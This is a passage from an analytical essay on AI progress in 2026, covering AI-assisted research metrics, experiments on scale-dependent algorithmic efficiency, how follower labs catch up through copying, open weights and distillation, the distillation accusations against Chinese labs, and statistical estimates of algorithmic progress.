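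A second OpenAI report followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the increase. Results also varied by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that its coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

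Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate measures who does the work, so it can't show how much faster the work goes.

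METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed directly. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. This is the best evidence that the mechanism has begun to work, but METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative material. Progress on clearly defined tasks may also overstate progress in research with vaguer goals.

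These figures compare OpenAI and Anthropic with their own past, so they don't show that the leaders are widening their lead over rivals. Neither company has comparable data for a developer with a tenth of its compute. Such a developer can rent the leaders' released models or run open-weight ones, and its research may have sped up just as much. The leaders' exclusive advantage is the time they spend using a new model internally before releasing it, plus any methods they keep secret.

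Leaders can also afford more AI help with research. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. For a follower with 200 researchers, the same usage would cost about $120 million over 250 working days, not including the cost of training models. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. A follower whose agents produced as many ideas as the leader's would still have only a tenth of the compute to test them.

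## Experiments on whether efficiency gains grow with scale

The lag calculations so far assume that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If that factor grows with scale, the biggest spenders gain most from each improvement, and if it shrinks, smaller developers gain most. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models of different sizes with old and new methods to test whether the factor changes.

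### A shifted curve or a steeper one

On a graph with logarithmic axes, a language model's excess loss falls along an almost straight line as training compute grows. A more efficient method's multiplier is the horizontal distance between the old line and the new one. If the multiplier is the same at every size, the method shifts the line to the left. If the method saves more in larger runs, it makes the line steeper, and the multiplier grows as the models get better.

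The slope is the exponent in the scaling law, excess loss = *A* × *C*^−α, where *C* is training compute. If a new method raises the exponent from α₁ to α₂, its multiplier grows in proportion to

*C*^(1 − α₁/α₂)

where *C* is now the compute that the old method would have needed. With equal exponents the power is zero, and the multiplier is the same at every size. Such an improvement is *scale-independent*. One whose multiplier changes with size is *scale-dependent*.

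### Removing parts from a small Transformer

Three of the MIT researchers behind the meek models argument worked with four colleagues to look for evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025; since revised) sets out to explain an estimate, based on released models, that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

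They started with a modern version of the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. The model had only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most parts mattered little. The largest saving, 1.87x, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A newer optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, saved 1.67x, and a newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44x. Different learning rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 percent.

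Multiplying all the gains together, including the one from replacing an older type of network with an early Transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7x. When the researchers compared the oldest and newest designs directly, they measured 7.9x. They suggest that the parts of a modern model suit one another, much as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Swapping out a single part therefore exaggerates what that part contributed. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, and reading the gains from individual training runs instead of fitted lines gives a total of 5.9x. The same problem would affect any estimate of progress made by multiplying published gains, or the many small multipliers that Amodei says companies find.

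### Transformers against older networks

Before Transformers, the leading language models were often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. A Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern Transformers, and "retro" Transformers that lacked four of the changes adopted since 2017. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

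The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so the Transformer's line is steeper. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an excess loss of 3.4, an easy target, and 29 times less to reach 2.5, a harder one. By the formula above, the saving nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Extending the lines to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a saving of about 77x.

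The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the four later changes together gave a small saving that hardly depended on size. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to the exponent.

### Dividing compute between size and data

The other scale-dependent change in the paper is a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and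 text should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after DeepMind's model. Later work traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of his group's models and partly to parameters the group had left out of its count.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of this change without running experiments. They assumed that Hoffmann's equation was correct and calculated how much compute Kaplan's advice would have wasted. By their formula, the correction saves almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 at 10²¹ and about 7 at 10²³. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and finding it took a series of expensive runs. Nobody knows how closely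 most developers followed either recipe, so the actual savings may have been smaller than these figures.

### What the 88 percent means

To estimate the total gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for the training compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers trained on Kaplan's recipe gives a 352x gain, the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7x, and all the scale-independent changes combined give 2.6x. These gains multiply to about 3,360x.

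Since these factors multiply, their shares add up only when measured in logarithms. The logarithm of 352 × 3.7 is 88 percent of the logarithm of 3,360, so the two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct. By the same measure, they account for about 72 percent of the 22,000-fold estimate the researchers set out to explain.

A developer at a much smaller scale would have seen far less progress. The paper suggests that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might yield only a 20x gain, less than the 32x expected from better chips under Moore's law.

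The result also means that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. If developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers once and then only increased compute each year, their models would outperform LSTMs trained with the same compute by a growing margin. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs would therefore rise every year, even though nobody had invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this effect for a series of growing Transformers with one later improvement, worth a constant 2x. Efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers.

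### A second set of experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a similar distinction between "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" innovations in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The University of Chicago group first estimated gains from published results. They estimated a gain of 20x to 50x for the Transformer and 7x to 11x for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only a few of a model's many sub-networks for each token. They classed both as compute-dependent, and estimated gains of less than 2x for each innovation they classed as compute-independent.

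They then trained small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. The table gives the compute multiplier for each technique. A value below one means the technique made training use compute less efficiently.

| Technique | Classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
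| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| The three independent techniques together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sanderson and colleagues read the first two rows as confirmation, since the dependent techniques improved with size. But neither technique saved any compute at either size, and the main purpose of multi-query attention is to make finished models cheaper to run. The experiments didn't test the two innovations with the largest estimated gains, because they left out mixture of experts and had no older network to compare the Transformer with. The combined gain from the "independent" techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. That result would favour small developers, but it may be an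 effect of stopping early, because a full-size run of this model takes about 600,000 steps.

Josephson (2025), one of the co-authors, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, writing that compute-dependent advances might account for 99 percent of the cumulative gain. That figure rests almost entirely on the literature estimates rather than the training runs. A reader of the essay's LessWrong copy objected that the tests were unclear and that Transformers are well known to be a huge improvement even in very small models. The 7.9x gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured with tiny models supports the objection. The Transformer's advantage seems to grow with scale, but small developers got a good part of it too.

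### How far the lines can be extended

The largest LSTM in the MIT experiments had 20.5 million parameters and took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The 3,360x figure comes from extending the fitted LSTM line five orders of magnitude beyond that, an extrapolation that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls heroic. Even the 29x figure seems to need some extrapolation, because on the fitted line an LSTM would reach the harder target only at around 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

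The extended lines can be checked against outside results up to the scale of 2017. Sanderson and colleagues derived their 20x to 50x estimate from the translation results in the paper that introduced the Transformer, where the best older systems used between 7.7 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 77x from the extended lines is higher but of the same order of magnitude. Few results exist to check the lines beyond that scale, because developers stopped building large LSTMs.

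Small errors in the slopes can greatly change the estimated total gain when the slopes are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every case, so the ranking is much more certain than the total.

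The slopes also depend on how well the researchers tuned each network, and little has been published on tuning LSTMs as they get larger. *xLSTM Scaling Laws (2025)* reports that a modernised LSTM reaches a lower loss than a Transformer for the same compute. Nobody had that design in 2017, so the result doesn't change the historical comparison, but it suggests that the shallow slope is specific to older LSTMs rather than common to all LSTMs.

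Tuning has also caused a dispute over whether the gains from newer optimizers shrink as models grow. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice. The best ones were 1.4x as efficient as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1x as efficient in models with 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the gains hold steady if researchers adjust the settings properly as the model grows.

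### Mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture of experts but took a constant 2x gain from the literature, the largest scale-independent gain in their total. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group worked with much larger models. They trained more than 300, of up to 28 billion parameters, and found instead that the advantage over ordinary "dense" models rises with compute as a power law. They predicted a gain in compute efficiency of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP. To check, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss using less than a seventh of the compute.

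That is the best evidence of scale dependence in any of these studies, because the researchers trained a model close to the size they were making claims about. It also weakens the idea that every efficiency gain since 2017 has been scale-independent. In August 2026, the research organisation Forethought replied to the MIT paper in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using this result to argue that the paper might understate scale dependence. But the question isn't settled. In the theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), mixture-of-experts models have the same exponents as dense ones, and adding experts can mainly change the constants, which would make the advantage roughly the same at every size.

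### Better data may help small models more

None of the MIT experiments varied the training data, which may be the larger source of progress. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) trained seven generations of open model recipes on seven generations of open text collections, from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, newer data reduced the compute needed by 12x and newer recipes reduced it by 3.7x. Together they reduced it by about 15x, well short of the 44x that multiplying the two gains would predict. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall between network parts.

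Patel and Han expect the balance to change in larger runs. A small model has little spare capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb almost any text. Many improvements to model recipes also save no compute in small runs because they are meant to keep very large runs from breaking down.

Another experiment supports them on data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. A model with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered ones, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text. So the gain from filtering shrinks with compute and then turns into a loss. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that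 filtering will start to hurt only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. For now, filtering should still help everyone, and it probably helps small developers most.

There is much less evidence about the training that follows pretraining. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes, so it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. It thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, but says nobody has measured how the savings change with compute. This is a large gap, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

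### What a close follower loses

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have benefited more from algorithmic progress than smaller ones have. Good evidence supports the direction of that claim for the two big changes of 2017 to 2022. How much the difference matters depends on how far behind the smaller developer is.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have 17 percent more excess loss than the leader if both used LSTMs, and 24 percent more if both used Transformers. If both switch to Transformers, the tenfold gap in compute has the same effect as a 24-fold gap would with LSTMs, which is a real but modest handicap. For a university group with a thousandth of the leader's compute, the gap becomes equivalent to nearly 15,000-fold. Scale dependence therefore widens the gap between companies and universities far more than the gap between the leading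 company and its nearest rivals.

Scale-dependent efficiency gains affect the lag in another way. The lag formula requires the yearly efficiency gain at fixed compute, and the earlier examples used Epoch AI's figure of 3x. If part of that figure comes from old inventions paying off more as models grow, the formula counts the growth in compute twice. Patel and Han measured a gain of only 1.57x a year at fixed compute, in small runs and for pretraining alone. At that rate, with compute still growing fourfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 15 months behind instead of 11. A developer that started level with the leader and kept its compute flat for two years is 18 months behind instead of 13.

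Large developers may also be the first to find scale-dependent improvements, since these can look worthless in a small experiment. Josephson argues that tests on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips are large enough to reveal the effect, so leading companies don't need full-size runs, but few others can afford many such tests. Followers don't have to repeat the search once the result is public, however. Google researchers published the Transformer and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, and anyone could then use them. Leading companies now disclose much less. If one of them found another scale-dependent improvement and kept it secret, its advantage would grow with every increase in its compute.

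## Savings open only to followers

Followers have shortcuts that the first company to reach the frontier does not. Even if that company keeps its methods secret, releasing its model shows competitors that such a model is possible. They can then try to work out how the company built it. If the company sells access to the model, they can also train their own models on its answers.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether efficiency could let a company compete with leaders that have ten times its compute. The company could invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or use their models. Epoch AI asks whether each route helps companies with little compute more than those with a lot, since a trick that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

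A follower could overtake the leader only by inventing faster, and Epoch AI doubts that followers have an advantage there. A shortage of compute does push small companies to try risky ideas for saving it, while a leader has more to lose if a risky idea spoils an enormous training run. But leaders can test more ideas and pay more for the people who have them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the most important ideas, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

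### Copying methods

In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far better than earlier software. Within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team built a similar program called RoseTTAFold from little more than an outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90 percent. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it took about half as much compute to train.

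Something similar happened with reasoning models. After OpenAI released the first one, o1, in 2024, several developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, one of the fastest copiers was a company with a great deal of compute. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real delay would be longer than two weeks.

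Methods also spread from followers to leading companies, which read academic papers, study open models and hire researchers from poorer institutions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, traces the spread of Gated Delta Networks, which academics introduced in late 2024. The design changes how a model keeps track of earlier text. By mid-2026 Moonshot AI had built a related design into a model near the frontier, and Alibaba had switched its Qwen models to another related design.

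Epoch AI thinks copying does little to offset a tenfold gap because leaders and followers copy each other. It cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10 percent. Market value isn't compute, but the effect is small next to a factor of ten.

Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own model. At the growth rates in the earlier lag examples, the leader's effective compute nearly doubles in that time. In practice, followers rarely understand everything at once. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they are not just repeating known methods.

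The lag formula already assumes that followers have the leader's methods, so copying doesn't shorten the 11-month lag in the earlier example.

### Starting from someone else's model

Open weights save more because a developer that starts from a published model can skip pretraining. DeepSeek did this when it took several Qwen2.5 models, whose pretraining Alibaba had already paid for, and trained them further on outputs of its own reasoning model, R1.

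This kind of saving favours followers, since a leader gains little from a published model weaker than its own, but followers in any country can use it. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training. Sequoia points out that this was legal, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs this way.

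A developer that starts from open weights depends on what others choose to publish, and those choices change. Alibaba used to keep its largest models closed, but in July 2026 it announced that it would publish one with 2.4 trillion parameters. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but later seemed less committed to them. Open weights also give every competitor the same starting point, so a developer that wants to stand out has to add something of its own.

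### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't usually reveal those probabilities, so an outsider has to train on the text the teacher generates. People now use the word for both methods.

Training a student can take surprisingly little text. DeepSeek trained the Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from R1, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports for the students. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

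| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its total size is far larger than 37 billion.)

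Epoch AI finds that distillation cuts the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Epoch AI considers this difference suspicious and warns against judging distillation by a single test.

Part of the explanation may be that science questions need stored facts, which small models have less room for. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of larger ones, also tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. But the subject can't explain everything. The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 70 percent on AIME, which is also a mathematics test, and 69 percent on GPQA. MATH was probably too easy by then to measure how much of the teacher's ability the student lacks, since even a small model could score over 90 percent.

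Broader sets of tests suggest a smaller saving. Olmo 3, a fully open model from the American institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Ai2's method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. The token count also leaves out the resources used to prepare the data. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, recalls in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team relied on millions of hours of donated supercomputer time and cloud credits to generate artificial training text.

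OpenAI's mini models provide similar evidence. Their speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than the full models, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do much worse than the full models on some other tests.

These examples measure different things (tokens in one case, parameters in another), and Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. It tentatively guesses that distillation can cut a follower's compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

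A saving of that size would still shorten the lag a lot. If only the follower benefits, a threefold saving has the same effect as the private 3x multiplier in the earlier example, which cut the lag from 11 months to about 6. A fivefold saving would cut it to a little over 3 months. With a saving of more than tenfold, the formula would put the follower ahead, but the formula fails there because nobody can train on the outputs of a model that doesn't exist yet.

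### The accusations of 2026

American companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use in China. DeepSeek's requests concerned reasoning and the grading of answers, among other things, while Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated more on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

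OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Anthropic's later counts are much higher. In June it told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). By September, it put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

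| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work.

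DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. China's Ministry of Commerce later dismissed American accusations of distillation as lacking any evidence. It also said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

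The ministry was responding to a dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used his company's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

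### How much the outputs helped

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the resulting models. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it supports export controls on chips and says that people wrongly take those advances as proof that the controls have failed. In September it added that its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gave no figure.

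The NSA, CISA and FBI go further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say it greatly reduces the companies' costs and development time. They infer this mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Some details look unreliable. For example, the agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 using models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out later.

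Lambert disagrees. In his reply to Anthropic's February statement, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of comparable data. But he didn't consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities, and he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek is about 80 times as high, so his judgement doesn't cover everything DeepSeek is now accused of.

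Lambert's broader argument depends less on the counts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a post written after Kimi K3 came out, he explains that distillation matters most in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Distillation can help a lot when a developer enters a new field in which American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The developer then has to filter the data, generate more of its own and run extensive reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning has grown, imitation has contributed a smaller share of the final performance. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and researchers building open models have struggled to get better results by switching to stronger teachers.

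Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also thinks that distillation gives a useful start to reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Both are informed opinions rather than measurements. A proper test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the teacher's outputs and one without, but outsiders can't run it on Kimi K3. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from distillation is hard to measure from outside.

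The claim about Fable 5 is weaker than the general accusation against Moonshot. The security agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Anthropic's September report says only one distillation case involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. It says Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models.

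### Why copying doesn't win the lead

Lambert points out that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts at tasks, which another model's attempts can't replace. A follower can therefore buy examples from a leader, but it still needs chips, tasks and software for its own reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) says it avoided distillation in its model MAI-Thinking-1 because imitated abilities, though quicker to acquire, lack the robustness a model needs to keep improving over long training.

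A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it was trained from. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized model, was for a time ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. A follower might also overtake a leader's model by combining the strengths of several leaders' models or by adding good training of its own. But leaders can distil too, including from models they haven't released. A follower usually has to learn from a model that the leader has already had for some time.

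Leaders can lengthen this delay by keeping their best models private. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. It has also made Claude summarise its reasoning before answering, since a summary is less useful for training another model. But a company that withholds a model loses customer revenue it needs to pay for the next one. Uren notes that only extreme restrictions would probably have stopped Chinese distillation of Anthropic's best models, and only because they kept almost everyone else out as well.

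Cutting off access might not hold followers back for long. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on the investor's blog Interconnected, predicts a temporary setback for companies that rely on distillation. Independent developers would suffer most, according to the post, because large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products.

Followers could still affect the frontier by making it less profitable to lead. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that strong open models force leaders to accept lower margins, which leaves them less profit to reinvest and makes it harder to raise money. Epoch AI similarly argues that if copying let followers avoid the cost of research altogether, leaders would have less reason to pay for it. The gap might then shrink because the leaders slowed down. Lambert expects some slowing, but not enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among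 the world's most valuable companies.

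## Statistical studies of released models

Several research groups have estimated the pace of progress without training any models themselves. They collect the training compute, test scores and release dates of existing models, work out how much of the improvement in scores compute can explain, and count the rest as progress in methods. That progress can come from a better network, cleaner data or training on a rival's outputs, each of which should make a model score higher than older ones that took the same compute.

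*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to the way economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that extra inputs don't explain. The simplest version is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *C* is ability, *A* is efficiency and *T* is training compute. If ability on some suitable scale grows twelvefold while compute grows fourfold, efficiency must have tripled. But any error in the compute figures ends up in *A*. The equation also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, which isn't true of the Transformer.

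Researchers can measure catch-up progress by fixing a score and tracking how much less compute later models need to reach it. They can also fit one equation to all the models, large and small, to find how much scores rose over time at constant compute. The second method comes closer to measuring frontier progress, although it averages over every developer in the data.

### Threefold a year

The estimate behind much of the later debate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted standard samples of text, mostly from Wikipedia. Their equation adds time to a scaling law:

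*L* = (*A* / *N*^α) × e^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B* / *D*^β) × e^(−*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training data and *Y* the year. The two exponential terms modify an ordinary scaling law with no minimum loss. They make the loss fall every year for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, as if both the model and the dataset had grown.

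The fitted equation implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2x to 6x based on this work.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain with experiments. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which accounts for a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and because methods and scale improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The data also cover only pretraining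 and end before the first reasoning models.

### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

The equation assumes that all developers use the same methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can badly distort the result.

If one company has better methods than its rivals and also trains on more data, the equation attributes some of the benefit of its methods to the data, and so underestimates progress in methods. If the company instead uses less data because its methods already put it ahead, data looks less useful than it is, and the equation overestimates progress in methods.

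Whitfill estimated how large the error could be by simulating results for the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true growth rate of 45 percent a year. The equation gave a rate of 16.5 percent when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much developers' methods are assumed to vary.

One comparison suggests that the published estimate is too high. The exponent on data, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated growth rate of data efficiency is *b*/β in Whitfill's notation, so if β is nine times too small, the estimated rate is nine times too high. Dividing that exponential rate by nine would reduce a gain of 3x a year to about 1.13x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ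 for many other reasons, including the size of the models. Ho, writing later for Epoch AI, still described it as a potentially devastating rebuttal of the paper.

### Compute or "secret sauce"

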